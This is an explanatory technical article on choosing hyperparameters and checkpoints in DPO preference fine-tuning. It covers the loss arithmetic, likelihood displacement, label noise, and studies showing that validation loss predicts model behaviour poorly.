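# Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints in preference fine-tuning: validation loss and measured behaviour

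## Preference fine-tuning and the choice among trained models

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training tool, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". In practice the responses are usually whole answers. The labels come from human annotators or, in most popular public datasets, from a strong language model that rates the outputs of other models.

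Developers usually train with several hyperparameter settings, save several checkpoints from each run, and then have to choose one of the resulting models. The measure that takes the least compute is validation loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, computed on preference pairs held out from training. The main difficulty is that a model with a low validation loss may not behave well when it writes its own responses.

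### Two routes from preferences to a model

Preference fine-tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses by raising the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Someone must write or collect good responses for SFT. Making a preference pair is often easier because someone only has to say which of two responses is better.

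The older route from preferences to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask people to compare them, and fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

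$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the last phase the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The full objective subtracts a penalty:

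$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses written by the trained model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the trained model than under the reference. It is zero when the two models are identical. If a reference model answers "blue" and "green" half the time each, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.37. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because a model trained on reward alone can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

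Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. The best possible model is the reference model with every response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

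$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\,\ln Z(x) + \ln \pi(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\bigr]$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference in terms of the trained model and the reference model alone. Developers can fit it directly to the pairs, and the model does not have to generate any text during training.

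DPO takes much less effort than reinforcement learning, but the resulting model may be somewhat worse. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several comparisons found reinforcement learning slightly better than DPO, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and quick to iterate on. Open models that used DPO in 2025 include Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3.

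### The DPO loss

The DPO loss is the average, over all preference pairs, of

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\bigr)$$

where Δ_c is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response since the start, and Δ_r is the same amount for the rejected response. Writing π_θ for the model in training, with θ standing for its weights,

$$\Delta_c = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{chosen}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen}\mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_r = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{rejected}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected}\mid x)}$$

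The difference Δ_c − Δ_r is the margin. The hyperparameter β scales the margin, and σ turns the result into a probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is near 1.

The following invented pair shows the arithmetic. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it is negative and becomes more negative as the response gets longer.

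| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −20.0 | −22.0 |
| Log-probability under the trained model | −19.0 | −24.0 |
| Change | +1.0 | −2.0 |

The margin is 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0. With β = 0.1 the scaled margin is 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.554. If training had moved the two responses the opposite way, the margin would have been −3.0 and the loss about 0.854.

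Before the first update, the trained model is a copy of the reference model. Each ratio is then 1, so Δ_c, Δ_r and the margin are all 0 on every pair. Since σ(0) is one half, the loss starts at −ln ½ = ln 2, about 0.693, whatever the data and the value of β. In a sample log from walkinglabs' *Training Metrics*, a page from an online course, the training loss is 0.682 after five steps and 0.210 after 45. A validation loss above 0.693 means that the trained model fits the held-out preferences worse, by this measure, than the model it started from.

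In the table, the reference model already favoured the chosen response by 2.0 in log-probability, making it about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one. This difference does not reduce the loss, because it is subtracted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that without the subtraction a loss could reward responses that were already likely, when the aim is to learn how the model should depart from its starting point.

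The gradient gives the direction of each update. For every pair, it raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−β × margin). This weight starts at 0.5. It falls to about 0.43 for the pair in the table and would be about 0.57 for the reversed pair, so training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

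Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. It is a coarser summary of the same numbers, since a pair with a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a pair with a margin of 30. The name comes from DPO, which treats β log(π_θ/π_ref) as an implicit reward for a response. The "reward margin" that Hugging Face's software logs already includes β, so the pair in the table would appear there as 0.3, not 3.0.

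### Learning rate, β and the length of training

Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training. One of them, the learning rate, scales each update to the weights. If it is too low, the model barely changes and the loss stays near 0.693. If it is too high, updates can damage abilities the model already had. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that DPO appeared in May 2023 and that people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. In his textbook, he singles out "surprisingly low learning rates".

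β sets how strongly the objective holds the model to the reference. A large β keeps the model close, and a small β leaves it free to move far. The loss formula shows how this happens. To bring the loss on one pair down to about 0.127, the scaled margin has to reach 2. With β = 0.1 that takes a margin of 20, and with β = 0.01 it takes a margin of 200. As the scaled margin grows, the weight in the gradient shrinks towards zero, so a run with a large β stops pushing on a pair much earlier.

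The best β has to be found by experiment. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one test on movie reviews. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO is sensitive to how strongly β holds the model to the reference model, and argued that the reference model can limit the result. Lambert writes that β fixes the final KL divergence, because DPO steps towards the one solution that the data and β imply. This is true of the ideal end point, but an actual run stops before reaching it, so the learning rate and the number of updates also affect how far the model moves from the reference.

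The length of a run is usually given in epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, during the run, partly to guard against over-optimisation, where further training improves the objective but makes the model's actual responses worse. In RLHF, the reward-model score rises while quality falls. DPO has no separate reward model, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observed the same pattern when they trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They tracked the win rate, the share of prompts on which the language model GPT-4 judged the trained model's summary better than the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. In the runs with the loosest constraint, it peaked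 after only about a quarter of an epoch.

### The choice and the cost of getting it wrong

A configuration is one setting of all the hyperparameters. Each configuration gives a training run, and each run gives several checkpoints, so 18 configurations with 11 checkpoints each give 198 candidate models. The developer wants the one that comes closest to the target behaviour, which is what the model is meant to do when it generates its own responses, such as summarising accurately, answering customers helpfully, or refusing a certain kind of request.

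The developer needs a selection signal, a single number for each candidate, to rank the candidates. Validation loss and reward accuracy are possible signals. Both take little compute because the model only has to assign probabilities to existing text. A win rate is closer to most target behaviours but takes more work, since each candidate must generate responses and a judge must read them. Scores on public benchmarks are another option.

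The choice of hyperparameters can greatly affect the quality of the resulting model. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with many combinations of learning rate and β, and the best and worst configurations differed by about 295 Elo points. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best configuration would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The SFT model from which all the runs started was 176 points below the best configuration and roughly 120 points above the worst, so a developer who kept the worst configuration would have ended up with a worse model than the one they started with. A judge model supplied the ratings and each configuration was trained only once, so chance probably accounts for some of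 the spread.

Elo points, benchmark percentages and win rates have different scales. To compare selection mistakes across them, Mahadik and colleagues use normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the selected configuration}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

The scores are on the measure the developer cares about, whatever signal guided the selection. Regret is 0 if the selected configuration is the best one tested and 1 if it is the worst. With the Elo ratings above, keeping the SFT model and skipping DPO would give a regret of 176/295, or about 0.6. Any selection with a higher regret would have been worse than no preference fine-tuning.

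Regret compares a model only with the other configurations tested, so a model with a regret of 0 can still be poor if the whole set was poor, and a regret of 1 matters little if all the candidates are nearly equal. Calculating regret also requires a target score for every candidate. Researchers can collect these scores when they study selection methods, but a developer who had them all would pick the model with the highest score.

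### Training, validation and test data

A developer uses training data to fit the model's weights, validation data to choose which configuration and checkpoint to keep, and test data to estimate how good the selected model is. The developer should use the test data only after making the selection.

A separate test set is needed because the model that wins a comparison has usually been a little lucky. Suppose a developer measures 50 models, each with a true win rate of 50%, and uses a different sample of 100 prompts for each. The measured win rates will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the highest will typically be around 61%. On new prompts, the same model would fall back to about 50%.

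In preference fine-tuning, computing validation loss and reward accuracy requires held-out preference pairs, but computing a win rate requires only held-out prompts, because the candidate models generate the responses. Mahadik and colleagues set aside 1,300 of their 259,922 pairs (0.5%) to compute validation loss and used public benchmarks for the other measures. A benchmark's official test questions become validation data once a developer uses scores on them to pick a checkpoint.

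## What validation loss on preference pairs measures

The DPO validation loss is an average over held-out pairs, and each pair's contribution depends only on β and the margin. Two models with the same margins on those pairs have the same loss, even if they write very different responses. The loss has no term for any of the practically unlimited number of other responses a model could give to the same prompts.

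### Responses that the model did not write

Preference data is on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy if people or other models wrote them. Many preference datasets are off-policy. Validation loss is usually an off-policy measure, while win rate is an on-policy one.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a fixed set of pairs were better at telling which of two given responses was preferred, but wrote worse responses, than models trained on fresh pairs generated by the models during training. Both groups used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the margin towards a fixed target.

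A model can have a low loss on a held-out pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. This is because the loss measures change from the reference model, which may have strongly favoured the rejected response. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability is 20 higher than the chosen response's under the reference model, and training shifts the difference by 10 towards the chosen response, a margin of 10. With β = 0.1 the loss is 0.313, well below the starting value of 0.693, and reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. But the rejected response's log-probability is still 10 higher, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. The chosen response becomes the more probable one only when the margin exceeds 20, which corresponds to a loss below 0.127.

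Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the reference model gives the rejected response a lead of c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below −ln σ(βc). They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. This does not necessarily mean that the model behaves badly, because longer responses have lower probabilities, so a good but long response can rank below a short one. Chen and colleagues do not recommend this kind of ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

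### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In the worked pair from the previous section, the chosen response gained 1.0 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 2.0, for a margin of 3.0. If the chosen response had lost 7.0 and the rejected one 10.0, the margin and the loss would have been the same, but the model would have become about 1,100 times less likely to write the chosen response. Since the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, other responses must have gained the probability these two lost.

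Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one-token answers and a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This displacement was benign because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

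In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses per request from each model and labelled refusals as preferable. DPO reduced the loss, but the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on held-out requests dropped by similar amounts.

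This happens because the two responses are so similar. For more than 70% of the requests, both were refusals. An update that lowers the probability of one refusal tends to lower the probability of the other, because the model's internal representations of them are similar. Razin and colleagues derived the effect exactly for one-token answers. A language model stores a vector for every token, and the tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the subtraction can remove most of the negative meaning they share, and a token with the opposite meaning can then become more likely.

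For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations and tested it on subsets of 512 pairs. Training on subsets with higher scores reduced the log-probability of the chosen responses more, and training on subsets with low scores increased it. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *3D-Properties* how displacement develops over a run. They calculated that the loss has a steeper slope with respect to the rejected response's probability than the chosen one's, by a factor equal to the chosen probability divided by the rejected probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, for example, the slope is 100 times as steep for the rejected response. As the rejected response becomes rare, training therefore mostly suppresses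 it and does little to promote the chosen one. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, and responses that appeared in no pair gained probability.

Displacement is common in full-sized runs and can continue for several epochs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs to summarise forum posts. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% became still less probable in every later epoch. The model's win rate against its starting point was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that resists displacement, the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout. This suggests that displacement contributed to the decline, although the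 new loss also changes other parts of training.

The chosen response's log-probability can fall during training without dropping below its starting value. *ACPO* (2026) reports a run on a model that handles images and text in which the implicit reward for chosen responses rose, then declined to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses sank to −25. Nearly all of the margin of 27 came from making rejected responses less likely, but the chosen responses were still more likely than at the start.

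The harm from displacement depends on the task. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement there may usually be benign. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, because few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

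Developers can detect displacement by logging the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability next to the loss. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared 16 DPO configurations for a customer-service agent and found this number more useful than the margin or reward accuracy. The three configurations that the paper sets out in detail were:

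| Outcome | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, deployed | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Overfitted | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Lost earlier abilities | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

The worst of the three had the largest margin and the highest reward accuracy. The evidence comes from one 9-billion-parameter model and 161 preference pairs, so a chosen reward of zero is a warning level, not an established cut-off.

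Another remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses such a term to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 pairs. A validation loss that includes the term depends on the margin and also rises if the chosen responses become less likely. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, but removing similar pairs raised the refusal rate more.

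### β, confidence and a few costly pairs

The size of the loss also depends on β and on how confident the model is. For example, a model might have a margin of +20 on nine held-out pairs and −20 on a tenth. The table gives the mean loss for these margins, for margins twice as large, and for the original margins with a smaller β.

| Margins | β | Reward accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of +20, one of −20 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.327 |
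| Nine of +40, one of −40 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.418 |
| Nine of +20, one of −20 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.553 |

The first and third rows could describe the same model scored with different values of β. The training objective includes β, but the finished model doesn't use it to write responses. Scoring the model with a different β therefore changes its loss from 0.327 to 0.553 without changing the text it produces. When two runs use different values of β and each reports its loss at its own value, part of the difference in loss comes from β and not from the models.

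This distortion can favour either a large or a small β. Margins of ±20 give a lower loss at β = 0.1 than at 0.02, but margins of ±40 give a loss of 0.418 at β = 0.1 and 0.327 at β = 0.05. Comparing only runs with the same β removes this distortion but does not make the loss reliable. Mahadik and colleagues found that loss correlated weakly with benchmark scores overall, and inconsistently even at a fixed β.

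The second row shows the effect of confidence. With a scaled margin of 2, the model's implied probability that the chosen response is better is 88%, close to its accuracy of 90%, so it is well calibrated. Doubling the margins raises the implied probability to 98% while accuracy stays at 90%, and the loss rises because the model is now overconfident. For ten pairs with margins of equal size and one error, the lowest possible loss is 0.325, at a scaled margin of ln 9, or about 2.2.

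A single pair causes most of this change. The pair with the negative margin accounts for 65% of the total loss in the first row and 96% in the second. The loss on each of the nine correct pairs started at only 0.127, so greater confidence could reduce it only slightly. The loss on an incorrect pair has no upper limit, and it grows by almost 1 for each unit the scaled margin falls further below zero. A rising validation loss can therefore mean that the model is getting worse on many pairs, or only that it has become more confident in a few errors. The median loss distinguishes these cases, and here it falls from 0.127 to 0.018 as the mean rises.

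*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) addresses the same problem for classifiers in general. It splits validation loss into calibration error, which a developer can remove after training by rescaling the model's confidence, and refinement error, which remains after the best rescaling. The two errors reach their minimums at different points in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss generally minimises neither. The paper proposes rescaling each checkpoint's confidence before comparing losses.

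In DPO, changing β at scoring time is such a rescaling. A developer could score each candidate at the β that minimizes its validation loss. All three rows of the table would then have a loss of 0.325, and runs trained with different β would be on a common scale. The rescaled loss would still not show likelihood displacement, because it depends only on the margins.

### Errors and biases in the labels

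Held-out pairs usually get their labels from the same source as training pairs, so their labels have the same faults. In the ten-pair example, the pair with the negative margin may be mislabelled. If so, the model ranks all ten pairs correctly, and doubling the margins would raise the loss only because it would strengthen the model's correct preference on the mislabelled pair.

Labels can often be wrong, especially when software builds the pairs. Tang made candidate pairs for the customer-service agent by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, then checked them against the benchmark's record of correct actions. The check removed 12% to 57% of the candidates, depending on the type of customer service, because the supposedly bad action was correct or the supposedly good attempt already contained an error.

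In some labelled pairs, the two responses are identical or nearly so. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives one example in which the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is the same sentence without "the protagonist" and "a". In another, both responses are "Female". Identical responses have a margin of zero under every model, so such a pair adds 0.693 to the total loss whatever the model has learned. Pairs with near-identical responses are also the most likely to cause displacement.

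Reasonable raters also disagree about some pairs, and DPO's ideal margin depends on how much they disagree. Chen and colleagues show that if a share α of raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal margin is (1/β) ln(α/(1 − α)). With β = 0.1, this is about 22 at 90% agreement and about 4 at 60%. With complete agreement, no finite margin is large enough. Most datasets record only one label per pair, so a developer cannot tell whether a small margin reflects a weak model or disagreement among raters.

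A systematic bias is harder to notice than random error. Chen and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones. If the labellers favoured length for its own sake, a model that learns to do the same will have a low loss on held-out pairs, because the held-out labels share that bias. Length also affects the loss directly, because a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 250, and training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02. The two responses gain 8 and 5, which gives a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.554, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

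### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which evaluations of a model can be justified from preference data alone. They impose two requirements. An evaluation should respect preferences, so that responses people prefer count for more. It should also respect prevalences, so that a response counts according to how often the model writes it. They prove that only one family of evaluations meets both:

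$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim a}\,\bigl[\,h\bigl(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Each measure in this family compares a response y from the trained model with a response y₀ to the same prompt from a comparison source, called the anchor. It applies an increasing function h to the probability that people prefer y to y₀, then averages over prompts and responses. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is the model's average reward minus a constant. Reward accuracy and validation loss are not in this family, because they give weight to held-out responses that the model might almost never write.

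They also prove that DPO lacks a property they call win rate-correspondence, in which any improvement in the training objective also improves win rate. An invented example shows how the objective can improve when win rate does not. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and everyone prefers A to B and B to C. The validation set has 100 pairs: 98 with A preferred to B, one with A preferred to C and one with B preferred to C.

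| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 49% | 60% | 20% |
| Probability of B | 49% | 38% | 0.2% |
| Probability of C | 2% | 2% | 79.8% |
| Validation loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.501 |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 55% | 16% |

Model 2 has a much lower loss because it separates A from B by a wide margin, and 98% of the pairs compare A with B. But it writes C, the worst response, about four times out of five. The validation set correctly labels C as worse, but in only two pairs. The loss weights each response by how often it appears in the data, whereas the win rate weights it by how often the model writes it.

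The theorem does not require the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the true preference probabilities are available for whatever the model writes, but in practice a developer has an imperfect judge model and a limited sample of prompts. It also leaves open the choice of h and of the anchor, and two members of the family can rank the same models differently. The theorem takes the preferences as given, so if the people or models who supply them favour length, longer responses will raise the win rate. The result on DPO shows that a lower loss can occur with a lower win rate, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

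### When validation loss is informative

Validation loss is still worth recording because it requires no new text, no judge, and no random sampling. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate. The loss also varies smoothly, so it can show small improvements long before a win rate on a few hundred prompts would change by more than chance.

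Validation loss is particularly good for detecting a failure to learn. If the loss stays near 0.693 on both training and held-out pairs even at higher learning rates, the labels probably contain little that the model can learn. If the training loss falls while the validation loss climbs above 0.693, the model has fitted its training pairs in a way that does not generalise, though a few confident errors on held-out pairs can produce the same pattern.

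In an ideal case, loss and behaviour would agree completely. If the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs covered every response the model might write, and the loss reached its exact minimum, training would produce the best possible model under the RLHF objective. Real runs have few pairs per prompt and stop well before the minimum.

Loss and ranking accuracy on preference pairs are most likely to agree with win rate while the model is still close to the reference. Chen and colleagues followed a model through one epoch of DPO and measured its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge. Early in the run, the win rate and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose together. Later the win rate fell, even though the ranking was still improving and the test loss was still going down. They suspect that pushing the margin far from the reference damages general writing abilities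 learned in pretraining.

On-policy pairs should also help, since the loss then covers text that the model is likely to write. In Yan and colleagues' toy model, displacement was mildest when both responses were likely under the starting model. But Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were also on-policy, and the loss was still badly misleading because so many pairs consisted of two refusals. The responses in a pair also need to differ in the way the developer cares about.

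Validation loss is therefore most trustworthy for comparing candidates when they all share the same reference model, β and validation pairs, when the labels reflect the target behaviour, and when the chosen responses have not become less likely. A developer can check the last condition in each run from numbers the training software already computes.

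## How well validation loss predicts behaviour

In most experiments on DPO, validation loss has been a poor guide to which model behaves best. Results for supervised fine-tuning are mixed, though in one study of four commercial tasks, lower loss usually went with better responses.

### Comparing DPO configurations

The most detailed evidence on DPO comes from Mahadik and colleagues, whose main comparison covers 70 trained models. They used Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same SFT stage and then one epoch of DPO on 258,622 preference pairs (about 2,031 updates).

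They tested the same nine configurations at every size, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added settings that looked promising at a particular size, for a total of 10 configurations at each of the two smallest sizes and 15 to 18 at the others. After training, they computed each model's DPO loss on the 1,300 held-out pairs.

Mahadik and colleagues also ran every model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares the trained model's free-form responses with another model's. The other seven are fixed-answer benchmarks covering science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following formatting instructions. Because the benchmarks have different scales, the researchers converted each score to standard deviations above or below the average for that model size. They then averaged the converted scores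 separately for the chat and fixed-answer benchmarks, and calculated normalised regret from those averages.

| Benchmarks | Mean regret of the lowest-loss configuration | Rank correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven fixed-answer | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Four chat | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| All eleven | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same configurations. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here and below, a positive value means that configurations with lower loss tended to score higher.

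If the scores were evenly spaced between the best and the worst, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.5, so choosing by validation loss was about as good as choosing at random. The fixed-answer group has more benchmarks than the other group and therefore has more weight in the average over all eleven. Weighting the two groups equally made little difference, giving a regret of 0.57 and a correlation of 0.16.

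The worst result was at 0.6 billion parameters, where the configuration with the lowest loss had the lowest chat score of all ten. That size is a weak test because two judge models ranked its configurations differently. Without it, the mean chat regret for the other four sizes is still slightly over 0.5.

Some of the mismatch could come from comparing losses at different values of β. To check this, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the learning rates by loss within each value of β and combined the ranks. They did the same with reward accuracy, which does not change when β rescales a model's margins. The training software logged this accuracy on the training pairs, not the held-out pairs. The table shows how each measure correlated with the average over all eleven benchmarks.

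| Model size (parameters) | Configurations | Loss, all configurations | Loss, fixed β | Reward accuracy, fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10 | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8 billion | 15 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

With β held fixed, validation loss predicted behaviour better at the two largest model sizes and worse at the smallest. A developer with a new model could not know in advance whether to expect a correlation of 0.67 or −0.67.

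Reward accuracy ranked the configurations almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes but no longer ranked them well at the larger sizes. This is probably because it mainly reflects how closely a model has fitted its training pairs, which tends to increase with the learning rate. At the two smallest sizes, the best configurations had learning rates at or near the top of the tested range, so a closer fit went with better scores. At the larger sizes, the best learning rates were lower, and fitting the pairs more closely no longer helped.

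The figures for individual sizes are uncertain. With ten configurations, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, and some of the comparisons at fixed β involve only three learning rates. The pooled figures are more reliable because they cover 70 configurations. With that many, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.12 in either direction, so the pooled values are hard to distinguish from zero, but they make a strong relationship unlikely.

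Noise in the benchmarks cannot explain the whole result, because the chat benchmarks gave fairly consistent results for the same models, and the loss did not predict the differences they measured. A more serious limit is that each configuration was trained only once. The comparison between loss and scores is fair because both come from the same trained models, but repeating the runs with different random seeds could produce different correlations and different best configurations.

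### A search that minimised validation loss

The shared grid covers a fairly narrow range of reasonable settings. Before building it, Mahadik and colleagues ran a wider search to minimise validation loss. At each model size, a search algorithm proposed 20 configurations, using the losses of earlier runs to choose later ones. β could be as high as 1, which is 25 times the largest value in the shared grid. Of the 100 runs, 93 had both a validation loss and a full set of benchmark averages.

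The next table shows how the run with the lowest loss at each size compared with the others.

| Model size (parameters) | Runs compared | Chat regret (rank) | Fixed-answer regret (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 20 | 0.26 (11th) | 0.12 (5th) |
| 1.7 billion | 18 | 0.89 (16th) | 0.36 (10th) |
| 4 billion | 19 | 0.48 (16th) | 0.00 (1st) |
| 8 billion | 16 | 0.15 (3rd) | 0.29 (9th) |
| 14 billion | 20 | 0.17 (5th) | 0.00 (1st) |
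| Mean | | 0.39 | 0.16 |

In this search, validation loss was a useful guide to fixed-answer scores. The mean rank correlation was 0.67, and at two model sizes the run with the lowest loss also had the highest score. For chat scores the mean correlation was only 0.16, and it was negative at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

Regret is relative to the worst run, so a few very bad runs make every other choice look good. The lower regrets here therefore do not necessarily mean that loss worked better than in the grid. At 8 billion parameters, for example, the run with the lowest loss had a regret of 0.11 across all benchmarks combined, but it ranked eighth out of 16. A wide search is more likely to include runs that barely train the model or damage it, and loss may be better at ruling these out than at finding the best of several reasonable configurations.

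The search also started from different SFT models. Their SFT loss covered the whole conversation, whereas in the main experiment it covered only the assistant's responses. Mahadik and colleagues therefore treat the search as preliminary and keep its results separate from the grid's.

### Loss and win rate during a DPO run

Validation loss could still be useful for the narrower purpose of deciding when to stop a run. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids the problem with β, because they all share the same value.

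In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested this on several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many language models, scored by GPT-4. They then measured each checkpoint's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. For every model, the win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell considerably.

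Checkpoints with a higher validation loss generally had better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the highest win rate. The win rate kept improving for a few epochs, so the loss probably reached its minimum too early, and a developer who stopped there would have missed later gains.

The loss used held-out UltraFeedback pairs and the win rate used AlpacaEval's prompts. This difference may account for some of the disagreement between the two measures. A developer whose validation prompts resemble the intended use might see less disagreement.

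In the one-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the win rate fell while the test loss was still improving, so stopping at the lowest loss would have been too late. Because the lowest loss can come either too early or too late, a simple rule such as "train one epoch past the minimum" would not correct the error.

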